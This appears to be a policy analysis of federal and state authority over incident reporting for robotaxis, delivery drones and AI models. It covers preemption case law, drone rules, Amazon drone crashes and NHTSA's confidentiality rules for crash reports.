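### Whether the federal government can demand local data

Sometimes a city or school district has the best evidence, as Austin did with its school bus videos. NHTSA can order Waymo to hand over its records, but it is less clear whether Congress could order Austin to hand over its videos.

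The Constitution limits Congress's power to give orders to state and local officials. The federal Brady Act temporarily required local law enforcement officers to run background checks on handgun buyers. Jay Printz, a Montana sheriff, objected to being made to carry out a federal program, and the Supreme Court agreed with him, 5 to 4, in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

The majority left open whether Congress could require state and local officials to provide information, and nothing more. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that laws requiring only "the provision of information to the Federal Government" did not raise the precise issue in the case. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, said the Court had rightly refrained from deciding whether "purely ministerial reporting requirements" were valid. Her example was a federal law that requires police to report missing children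 to the Justice Department.

A duty to send NHTSA a record of each stalled robotaxi would look much like the missing-children law. But a footnote in Scalia's opinion objects that the Brady Act made officers report information that belonged to them in their official capacity, and a fire department's dispatch log fits that description. Some lower courts have dismissed challenges to federal demands for information because they read *Printz* as approving such demands. The law review article *Can the states keep secrets from the federal government?* disputes that reading.

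The federal government can usually avoid the question by paying for the data. O'Connor mentioned a highway safety program that gives states money if they meet federal requirements, and Congress could require states to share robotaxi records as a condition of a similar grant. The federal government can also ask for the data, since a local agency with a complaint, such as the Austin school district, has reason to cooperate.

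States and cities face greater obstacles when they seek reports from the federal government. A state can order its own cities to record stalled cars and send it the results, but neither a state nor a city can order NHTSA to release the confidential parts of a company's report. To get those parts, they need a federal statute or the agency's cooperation.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and objected to "50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers AI laws in general, but two of its sections concern reporting.

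The president told the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. He also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

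The order itself displaces no state law. It gives instructions to federal officials, who must follow them "consistent with applicable law." Most of the work ran late:

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created; the department has backed suits in Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
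| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed for public comment on July 1 |
| FCC proceeding on a reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock had not started in late April |
| Recommendation to Congress for a national AI law | None | Published on March 20 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the delays in April. They matter for incident reporting because the FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce list. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) described the main federal attempts of the past year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not include an FCC standard.

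### What the agencies have argued in court and elsewhere

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order singles out. In April the department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its complaint challenged, among other things, the law's exemption for AI systems meant to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block the law, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement.

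In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists the First Amendment as the company's only legal theory, so a win for xAI would not establish that federal law displaces state AI laws.

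The FTC has come closer to a preemption argument. Its proposed statement says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory is that a state can't make a developer alter a model's truthful answers, because the altered answers might deceive consumers. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Colorado law was already gone by July. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not cover incident reports, because telling California about a stolen model doesn't change the model's answers.

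The First Amendment is a more plausible basis for challenging a reporting duty, and the executive order mentions it. But SB 53's form is short and factual, and the state keeps the report from the public. That is a smaller burden than having to publish opinions about one's own products.

Political pressure may have done more than litigation to hold back state reporting duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents and disclose their safety protocols, and would protect whistleblowers. The White House called the bill unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it earlier this year. He plans to bring it back next session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). But states overall were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News'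 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Whether an agency can preempt without a statute

A federal agency's regulation can displace state law even if the statute behind it doesn't mention preemption, but Congress must have given the agency power over the subject. The Supreme Court said so in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a telephone regulation case that the FCC lost. The Coast Guard met this condition in *Locke* because Congress had told it to write rules on accident reports.

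The FCC has no such instruction for AI models. In September 2025, three months before the order, it asked whether it should eventually examine state AI laws as part of an inquiry into obstacles to wired networks. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the agency override state and local policies that effectively prevent companies from building telecommunications networks. On December 18, California's attorney general and 23 others objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). They argued that if section 253 covered state oversight of software decisions, the FCC could regulate the whole economy, "from self-driving cars to the practice of law" (Broadband Breakfast, *State Attorneys General to FCC*).

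The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes the administration's plans, told the FCC that Congress had never given it this jurisdiction (EPIC, 2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has welcomed the president's instruction, but his statement quoted in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* doesn't settle the legal problem. The states have the better argument. Requiring a company to report a stolen model doesn't stop anyone from laying cable, and a president can't give an agency authority that Congress withheld. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expected the administration's legal theories to face significant obstacles in court (*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

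SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own reports. A demanding standard from any agency with the authority to issue one might therefore replace those reports with the state's consent, even though the FCC could not impose that change.

NHTSA is in a stronger position than the FCC, because section 30166 plainly lets it collect crash reports. It could issue a regulation declaring that its reports replace those of the states. States would respond that the power to collect reports from companies doesn't include the power to stop others from collecting them. A court might side with NHTSA if the agency could show that conflicting state forms were delaying or distorting federal reports. But the agency would first have to abandon the deference to states in the Department's strategy.

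### What would settle the question

A lawsuit could settle the question for one state's rule, if a company were willing to bring it. Liberty Mutual challenged a reporting duty that covered only 137 people in its health plan. A robotaxi company has more at stake in California, but it also needs the DMV's permit, which gives it a reason to file the reports and lobby Congress instead of suing. AI developers need no permit from the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 requires so little of them that a suit over its incident reports would hardly be worth the cost.

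Congress could settle the question for the whole country. The SELF DRIVE Act's express ban would do so for covered crashes. For AI models, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are changing their approach. Their bill as introduced would override state incident reporting duties, but on November 19 Trahan's office published a summary calling for "floor preemption," as Broadband Breakfast reported. Under that approach, the bill would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

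At a Washington panel on December 1, participants wanted different things from such a law. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, even though he has his own incident-reporting bill. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wanted one standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve direct conflicts, Keith reported.

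A federal floor would be easy to apply to deadlines. A 72-hour federal deadline would override California's 15-day deadline but not another state's 24-hour deadline. A floor would be harder to apply to rules about who receives a report. Suppose a state kept the federal definition and deadline but required a copy for its own emergency office. The state would call its law more protective because the copy gives it earlier warning, while a developer would call the copy a duplicate. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating in the bill whether a state may require a copy of a report already sent to a federal agency. It could add the same sentence to the Vehicle Safety Act for crash reports.

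## Drones as a test of federal control

Federal control of drones is close to what supporters of a single federal recipient for incident reports want for cars. By statute, the United States has "exclusive sovereignty of airspace", and the FAA decides who may fly a drone, where it may fly and what the operator must report afterwards. States and cities mostly control the ground below. Drone accidents therefore show what local officials learn when reports go to a federal agency that doesn't have to share them.

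### What drone operators must tell the FAA

Most businesses that fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds do so under Part 107 of the FAA's rules. The eCFR's *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting* requires the pilot to report, within 10 calendar days, any flight that caused a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or damage to property other than the drone. The pilot doesn't have to report the damage if the repair costs no more than $500 or the destroyed property was worth no more than $500.

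A pilot whose drone does $2,000 of damage to a roof must therefore file a report, but one whose drone breaks a $300 window or crashes a yard from a child doesn't have to. Pilots have 10 days to report, twice the five days that NHTSA allows for a serious robotaxi crash.

Pilots file reports through the FAA's website. According to an FAA privacy assessment (2026), the agency uses the reports to write rules, refine policy, plan safety outreach and investigate possible violations. The NTSB has its own reporting rules, and the pilots' association AOPA points out that an operator may have to report an event to one agency but not the other.

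The 10-day rule doesn't apply to the best-known delivery companies, because Part 107 doesn't cover air carriers. Amazon flies its deliveries under Part 135, the rules for charter and cargo flights. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates. They must report under the NTSB's rules and the terms of their FAA approvals, so their reports also go to federal agencies.

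In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Companies now need special permission for these flights. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (the initials stand for "beyond visual line of sight") describes reporting duties that are broader in several ways than those for robotaxis:

| Subject | Proposed drone rule | NHTSA's order on robotaxis |
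|---|---|---|
| Property damage | More than $500 | Any amount, except in some minor crashes |
| How much the fleet operates | Flight hours for each drone | Not reported |
| Unplanned stops | Unplanned and precautionary landings | Reported only if there is a crash |
| Loss of control or communication | Reported | Reported only if there is a crash |
| Security breaches | Unauthorized access to facilities, networks or data | Not reported |

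An unplanned landing is the drone equivalent of a stoppage event, and flight hours would let the FAA calculate accident rates. The proposal therefore shows that a federal agency can collect reports of the kind of noncrash events San Francisco has complained about for years. But the fact sheet mentions only the FAA as a recipient. Operators would keep each trip's flight path and altitude in their own records, so a city would have to ask the company or the FAA which drone had passed over a school.

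In early December 2026, the FAA was close to its December 7 deadline for finishing the rule, which Congress had set at 16 months after the proposal (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since July 10. The FAA had already published the proposal 11 months late, and in January it reopened public comment on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and give way to one another. That second round didn't cover the list of reportable events, so the list may have changed less than the right-of-way rules.

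### Remote ID

Remote ID works somewhat like a license plate that a drone transmits by radio. The FAA adopted the rule in January 2021, and it applies to nearly every drone that an owner must register. In flight, the drone broadcasts a serial number or temporary session number, its position, altitude and speed, the control station's position, the time, and whether it is in an emergency. An owner can add a broadcast module to an older drone, but the module transmits the takeoff point instead of the control station's position and leaves out the emergency signal.

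The signal travels over frequencies that phones use, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone close enough with the right app can read it. A resident can see that a drone is 200 feet above the house and that its pilot is standing in the park, but not who the pilot is. Only the FAA's registration database links a drone's number to its owner, and that database is not open to the public.

Police get the drone owner's name by asking the FAA, which has special agents who help law enforcement with drone cases. But in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the state and local police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. In June 2025 President Trump directed the FAA to give state and local agencies automated, real-time access to the identities linked to the signals, as far as the law allows.

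*How to Submit Impactful Public Comments*, an opinion piece from Autonomy Global, describes a proposal to encrypt the drone signal so that only trusted users or government agencies could read it. The FAA didn't accept the proposal, so the public can see where a drone is, though not who owns it. With robotaxis, by contrast, anyone can see that a stalled car belongs to Waymo, but the state's list of where and when its cars stalled remains confidential.

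Remote ID can't replace an incident report. The FAA dropped an early plan to have drones also send their data over the internet, so if nobody nearby picks up the broadcast, no government has a record of it. The signal also doesn't include the cause of a crash or a description of the damage. But it reaches people on the ground immediately. If a stuck robotaxi broadcast to nearby fire engines that it was waiting for help, that would be more useful to a fire captain than a report that reaches a state agency months later.

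### *Singer v. City of Newton*

In December 2016, before Remote ID existed, the city council of Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance requiring every owner of a drone under 55 pounds to register it with the city clerk. Michael Singer, a Newton resident and FAA-certified drone pilot, challenged four parts of the ordinance. The resulting 2017 decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Singer v. City of Newton*, is the best-known ruling on local drone rules.

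Singer first argued that federal law occupied the whole field, leaving cities no room. Judge William Young rejected that argument, because the FAA itself had written that state and local governments could best handle some matters, such as privacy. Young instead asked whether each provision conflicted with federal law, and found that all four did:

| Newton's rule | Why the court struck it down |
|---|---|
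| Register every drone with the city clerk | The FAA had called federal registration "the exclusive means" and required its approval for any local addition, which Newton never sought |
| Get the landowner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private property | FAA rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the two permission rules together amounted to a ban |
| Get the city's permission to fly over city property | Same reason, and the rule had no altitude limit, so it reached into navigable airspace |
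| Keep the drone within the operator's sight | The FAA already regulated this and could grant waivers, and Newton's rule allowed none |

Newton argued that its registry filled a gap left by a federal appeals court, which had ruled that the FAA couldn't require hobbyists to register model aircraft. Judge Young answered that Newton wanted to register all drones, not only hobbyists' models. Congress closed the gap in December 2017 by restoring the FAA's power to register hobby drones.

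The ruling left cities some authority over drones. Singer hadn't challenged Newton's bans on interfering with crewed aircraft and on using drones for surveillance, so they remained in force, and the judge noted that the city could redraft the parts he struck down. The FAA guidance he quoted lists land use, zoning, privacy, trespass and police operations as subjects that federal law generally leaves to states and cities. A commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, warned against reading the case as the end of local drone law and observed that Young hadn't decided how close to the ground federal airspace begins. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Young also deferred to an FAA fact sheet, and in 2019 the Supreme Court narrowed when judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rules.

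Under *Singer*, a city can't create its own list of drone owners without the FAA's approval, even if it never uses the list to ground anyone. The ruling has less bearing on accident reports. If a city required a company to call the local fire department within an hour of a drone hitting a building, the rule wouldn't limit where or how anyone flew, and the FAA's statement on registration wouldn't cover it. An operator would probably rely on *Locke*, the tanker case, and argue that federal accident reporting leaves no room for local reporting rules. Young cited *Locke* in *Singer* on the presumption against preemption. The operator would have a better chance of defeating the rule than a robotaxi company would, but a rule limited to emergency calls could well survive.

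### The crane in Tolleson

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, a small city near Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's factual record, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, gives most of the morning's events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | The crane arrives at the job site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstructions |
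| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the boom, and its battery catches fire on the ground |
| About 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so its crews weren't due to scan again for several hours after the crane went up. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet.

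Local first responders were the first officials at the crash, and federal agencies then took over the investigation. The FAA and the NTSB opened inquiries, and the NTSB released preliminary findings the same month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries. While the federal investigations were still open, it said it would restart them on Friday, two days after the crash, because it had finished its internal review (Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

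Tolleson's police had their own observations from the scene. The crash was the first drone collision reported to them since the service began in November 2024, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025). A police sergeant quoted in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) said the drones were believed to have been flying "back to back". The second drone's separate record on NTSB Reports suggests a gap of about nine minutes. Thanks to the NTSB, the city could also read the drone's track, the scan times and the crane's height within weeks. San Francisco has never had that much detail about the robotaxis that stalled in the December 2025 blackout.

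Those facts came too late to prevent the second collision. The crane operator had stopped work and was inspecting the first strike when the next drone arrived. If the nine-minute gap is right, a phone call might have let Amazon hold or reroute the second drone. Amazon could also have stopped it on its own, since the first drone's data had ended at 9:49. The useful safeguard would have been an emergency contact that worked within minutes, which San Francisco's dispatchers also lacked when they sat on hold with Waymo.

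Information from the ground would also have helped. A crane is easy to see, and a city that issues building permits may know where one is going up. In Tolleson, the most important information before the crash was the crane's location, which was local knowledge, and the flight data became useful only afterwards.

### The apartment building in Richardson

An Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, a Dallas suburb, at about 5 p.m. on February 4, 2026. City firefighters checked the drone, which was smoking on a walkway, and said it had never caught fire, according to FOX 4's *Amazon delivery drone crashes in North Texas*. A resident's video shows the drone moving slowly toward the building before pieces fell off (AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*).

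The radio station KIXS reported that emergency responders took the drone apart and that Amazon employees then carried away the wreckage. Amazon said it was investigating the cause and arranging repairs, and the FAA opened an investigation, according to *FAA Probes Richardson Crash After Amazon Prime Air Drone Hits Apartment*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. Amazon therefore had the flight data and the broken drone, while the city had its firefighters' account and a bystander's video.

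Errors spread easily without an official public account. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-written summary in an international database of AI incidents, mentions a "small grass fire", which contradicts the fire department's account.

The accident was part of a series that no single city could have seen. The same model, the MK30, had hit a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, a month after the Tolleson crashes. IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reports that an Amazon drone struck a garage in Michigan in November 2026 and that the FAA opened another investigation. Only the FAA could compare the accidents in all four places, which supports the pooling argument for a federal recipient.

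Richardson residents' larger complaint is about routine flights. By September 2026 they were protesting constant noise, low flights and a lack of intervention by regulators (Rowe (2026), *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*). The drones serve an area extending 7.5 miles from an Amazon warehouse, and the neighborhood can do nothing about them, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon's delivery drones are annoying an entire Texas neighborhood* (2026). Neither the FAA's accident rule nor the proposed list makes noise a reportable event, so the agency won't learn about it from incident reports.

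The FAA approved Amazon's flights in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), but local officials had a say at an earlier stage. *Amazon drone delivery could soon come to more Texans* (Rice, 2026) reports that some North Texans who live near an Amazon distribution center are upset that their community was among the first to approve drone deliveries. A city's main power over drone delivery is its control of land use, such as whether a warehouse may have launch pads. The best time for a city to ask the company for a direct phone line, notice of every crash within the city and regular noise figures is while it is deciding whether to allow them, much as Boston bargained with nuTonomy before its cars could operate more widely. Companies might agree voluntarily. If a city made these terms a condition of zoning approval, an operator could argue that the city was regulating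 flight, and a court would have to decide how far land-use power extends.

### Where local governments have a part

The federal government has also involved states and cities in its drone programs. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the UAS Integration Pilot Program, which tested drone operations from 2017 through 2020. State, local and tribal governments led the projects, with private companies as partners, and one aim was to try out ways for those governments to help develop and enforce federal drone rules. The program's successor, BEYOND, kept most of the same partners.

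These partners could see how a drone operation worked, including its problems, because they ran the tests. But their access depended on the project, and cities outside the program gained none. The first phase of BEYOND ended in 2025. The second will look at drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). These are mostly federal concerns, and studying them would not help a fire department get accident reports.

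Sightings are the only drone data that local people routinely send to the federal government and can read afterwards. Pilots, police and members of the public tell the FAA about drones that seem to be flying where they shouldn't, especially near airports. The agency receives more than 100 of these reports a month and posts them online with the date and city, so a police department can read the reports from the next town without asking for permission. Many of the reports are unverified, and some of the objects were surely not drones.

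Congress went further on drones that threaten people. Until late 2025, only a few federal departments had clear authority to jam or seize a drone, so police who saw one hovering over a stadium could look for the pilot but generally couldn't stop the drone. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense bill, extended that authority to state and local law enforcement agencies whose officers complete federal training and use approved equipment. Local officers can now act within seconds when a federal team may be hours away, but the federal government still decides who qualifies and which tools they may use.

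The debate over robotaxis has mostly lacked this kind of sharing. Representative Mullin's bill on emergency geofences comes closest, because it would also let local officials act immediately under federal standards. But neither the SAFER SKIES Act nor the geofence bill would give a city regular access to a company's accident reports.

### What carries over to cars and AI models

Aviation law doesn't transfer easily to road vehicles, because states have always policed the roads. Even for drones, a court rejected Singer's claim that regulation is entirely federal. A robotaxi company arguing that only NHTSA may receive crash reports would start from a weaker position than Singer did.

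The more important difference is who issues the permits. The FAA authorizes Amazon to fly and can withdraw the authorization, so accident reports go to the agency that can ground the drones. For robotaxis, states such as California hold that power, as the Cruise case showed. If reports should go to whoever can take the vehicle out of service, the drone arrangement supports sending robotaxi reports to the state as well as to NHTSA.

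The number of robotaxi collisions also limits the comparison. Tolleson could read a detailed federal account because the NTSB investigated a crash that injured nobody, but the agency couldn't do the same for each of the hundreds of robotaxi collisions in San Francisco. A city that gave up its claim to robotaxi reports in the hope of getting similar findings usually wouldn't get them.

Local responders face the same delay with drones as with robotaxis, because it doesn't depend on which government regulates the machine. City crews went to the drone crashes in Tolleson and Richardson, as they do when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a report due at a federal agency days later didn't help them. Supporters of a single recipient for incident reports can fairly reply that the reports were never meant to help in an emergency, but then they should also support hotlines and immediate local notice,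 which cost little and don't interfere with federal control.

Drones make a single federal recipient look better than it would be for AI models. Aviation has a licensing agency, long experience with accident reports, and an independent board, the NTSB, that investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal recipient for AI incidents but no equivalent of the NTSB. A drone that hits a building also leaves visible damage and wreckage, so the city finds out even if the company reports nothing. A hospital whose network fails because of an AI agent may have no such evidence of the cause, so its state would depend much more on what the federal recipient chose to pass on.

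## Whether shared reports can be used

A federal agency that wants to share its incident reports may not be allowed to share all of them. When NHTSA sought to renew its crash reporting order in 2026, the transportation departments of Virginia and Texas were among those that raised concerns about how much of the data the public can see. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that anyone, including a state, can read the public version on its website, but that it cannot release the confidential parts to third parties, "including state governments."

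A state or city that gained the right to read those parts might still be unable to publish them, quote them at a hearing or act on them. Companies argue that they would disclose less if governments could do these things.

### How a company keeps part of a crash report secret

eCFR's *Confidential Business Information* (2003) reproduces NHTSA's rules on confidential business information, which are in Part 512 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. On the crash report form, the company ticks a box beside the item it wants to protect. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the specific words, or its claim is invalid. It then sends NHTSA's chief counsel a letter explaining the harm that disclosure would cause. A company official must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the information has never left the company as far as the official knows.

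NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to accept a company's claim that information is a trade secret. Information that the company had to submit can qualify if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for NHTSA to get information in the future. If the chief counsel rejects the claim, the company normally has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration before NHTSA can publish the information.

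The rules set a deadline for that decision only when someone has requested the information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public records law. Otherwise the chief counsel may take any "reasonable period of time." The information stays secret until the decision, so a pending claim protects a company as much as one that NHTSA has granted.

NHTSA can still use confidential information. Its administrator can publish details of a possible defect if that would help carry out a recall. The agency can also give confidential material to congressional committees, courts, other federal agencies and contractors, but the list doesn't include states or cities. NHTSA probably couldn't add them just by rewriting Part 512, because the underlying statute also allows disclosure only in specified ways (Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of information by the Secretary of Transportation*).

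NHTSA may release confidential information with the company's consent, and a state that issues permits could already make that consent a condition of the permit. California's DMV instead requires the full report directly from the company.

Companies can claim confidentiality only for the software version, the operating conditions and the narrative. NHTSA reasons that the police and its own crash databases already make the other kinds of information widely available. It warns companies that it intends to publish that information and makes no promise to protect it. This matters legally because the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that business information a company keeps private is confidential at least when the government has promised to protect it.

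### How much companies redact

Most companies don't use the protection. Tesla does, and it files most of the reports on Level 2 systems:

| Type of report | Tesla | Other large reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis and other automated driving systems | Redacted every narrative until spring 2026, then released all 17 | Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility publish detailed narratives |
| Level 2 driver assistance | Redacts 99.9 percent of narratives, and nearly all software versions and operating conditions | GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives |

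These figures come from Electrek, an electric vehicle news site that has campaigned against Tesla's redactions, but anyone can check the redactions in NHTSA's public file.

The 17 robotaxi crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. For most of that time, city officials using the federal file could see that a Tesla had hit or touched something but not how. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, in seven crashes another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In six others, the car hit a fixed or parked object, such as a chain across a parking lot entrance or a utility pole. In two more, remote human operators took over stuck cars and drove one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade.

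A city would respond differently to each kind of crash. If human drivers keep running into stopped robotaxis, better signals or warning lights might help. If remote operators cause crashes, the city would ask about their training and the delay on the video link. Without the narratives, the public file lumped these crashes together, which also hurt Tesla because readers could attribute all 17 to its software.

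The Level 2 file is much larger. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the industry's reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. By October 2026 the site had matched nine of the redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news by comparing the city, month, time and vehicle. In Moraine, Ohio, a motorcyclist died after a collision with what local outlets called a sedan, but the federal report describes a Tesla Model X with its driver assistance engaged.

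Such a match shows that the federal file can hold a basic fact about a death that is missing from the local public account. It doesn't show that the software caused the crash, and the police may have known more than they told reporters. A county prosecutor in Illinois is now reviewing another of the nine cases.

State officials want at least one of the redacted items. In May 2026 the association of state motor vehicle administrators asked NHTSA to add a field showing whether a system was within its approved operating conditions when it crashed (*Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*, 2026). The form already has that field, but Tesla's answers are redacted in the public file.

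### What the courts have accepted as secret

The Washington Post sued under FOIA for the withheld details of Tesla's crashes. Tesla argued that competitors could use the hardware and software versions to judge how well each one worked and count the crashes linked to it, according to Electrek.

In spring 2026 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., mostly agreed. The judge found that Tesla's version data and crash narratives were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But NHTSA had not shown that releasing the data on operating conditions would do any harm. In September 2025 another judge in the same court had upheld NHTSA's decision to withhold other information about Tesla (Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025)).

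In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it lets Tesla redact crash details when the agency's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The ruling partly answers their question, because the judge accepted the claims for narratives and software versions. NHTSA has a much weaker excuse for the operating conditions, which Tesla was still redacting in October, according to Electrek.

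Tesla is right that a rival could learn something about its progress by knowing which software version was running in each crash. But a state engineer would also need to sort crashes by version to find out whether they rose after an update. No redaction of public reports can block the rival without also blocking the public. The best argument for sharing reports with regulators under a duty of secrecy is that it would let the engineer see the versions without revealing them to the rival.

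The argument is weaker for narratives. A crash on a public street has witnesses, and often a police report. Tesla's rivals publish their narratives and have stayed in business, and Tesla itself released all its robotaxi narratives within weeks of the ruling. Tesla may have more to lose from releasing its Level 2 narratives, since it reports far more of those crashes than any other company, but bystanders could have seen most of what happened in them.

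### When a state or city holds the report

Every state has a public records law that requires state and local agencies to release documents on request unless an exemption applies. The exemptions for trade secrets differ from state to state. If NHTSA sent a confidential narrative to agencies in all 50 states, a resident of any state could request it. One successful request would make it public everywhere, so its confidentiality would depend on the state law that protects it least.

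In 2025, Reuters requested the city of Austin's correspondence with Tesla about the company's planned robotaxi service. Texas law lets a city ask the state attorney general whether it must release a company's information, and the company can object. Tesla objected that the material was confidential, so the decision fell to the attorney general rather than to Austin or Tesla.

In a similar dispute in California, someone requested Waymo's application to the DMV to run driverless cars, and Waymo sued the department in January 2022 to keep parts of it secret. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the next month. The DMV could use the whole application to decide on the permit, but the public could not check its reasoning against the redacted parts.

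Companies have also cited secrecy to keep information from the regulator itself. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise declined to give the California Public Utilities Commission the date and mileage of each trip or the zip codes where rides took place, according to the San Francisco news site The Frisc. They cited competition and riders' privacy and supplied quarterly totals instead. The commission therefore knew that Waymo's cars had driven 73,795 miles in March 2023 but not in which neighborhoods. Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said the companies could have provided location data without revealing business secrets.

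Riders' privacy matters more than competition here, but a zip code with thousands of residents usually can't identify anyone. Public agencies already protect privacy in crash records by removing names and addresses.

### The secrecy rules in the SELF DRIVE Act and SB 53

The February substitute for the SELF DRIVE Act tries to close the gap between federal secrecy and state disclosure. State and local agencies that read the repository's reports would have to follow Part 512. SB 53 keeps AI developers' reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) out of the state's public records law altogether:

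| | NHTSA today | SELF DRIVE Act substitute | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Up to three items, if the company claims them | Whatever qualifies under Part 512 | The entire report |
| Who decides | NHTSA's chief counsel | Not specified for state and local readers | The Legislature already has |
| Who else in government may read it | Mostly federal bodies | "Relevant" state agencies, including some local ones | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
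| What the public gets | Most of each report, monthly | A public data system, subject to Part 512 | A yearly summary without names |

The U.S. House bill would protect shared information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and the Privacy Act, but neither federal law applies to a state agency's own records. A court would probably still find that the bill overrides state public records laws, because the clause would otherwise do little and many of those laws already exempt information that federal law makes confidential. But a reporter in Texas or California would have reasonable grounds to sue for the records, and the bill could prevent that lawsuit by mentioning state public records laws.

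Part 512 also fits a state agency badly because it was written for NHTSA. It lets NHTSA give a confidential narrative to a congressional committee, but it has no equivalent clause for a city council or a fire department. If San Francisco's transportation agency read a confidential narrative about a robotaxi that hit a fire engine, a literal reading of Part 512 would require the company's consent for the agency to show it to the firefighters who were there.

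The agency that read the report could still act on it, because Part 512 restricts disclosure but not use. A state DMV could cite the confidential passages in a private letter suspending a permit, since the company already knows what its own report says. If the company appealed, the DMV would have to ask for a court order or a closed hearing before using the passages in public. NHTSA can publish confidential facts to support a recall, but the bill doesn't clearly let a state publish them to explain a suspension.

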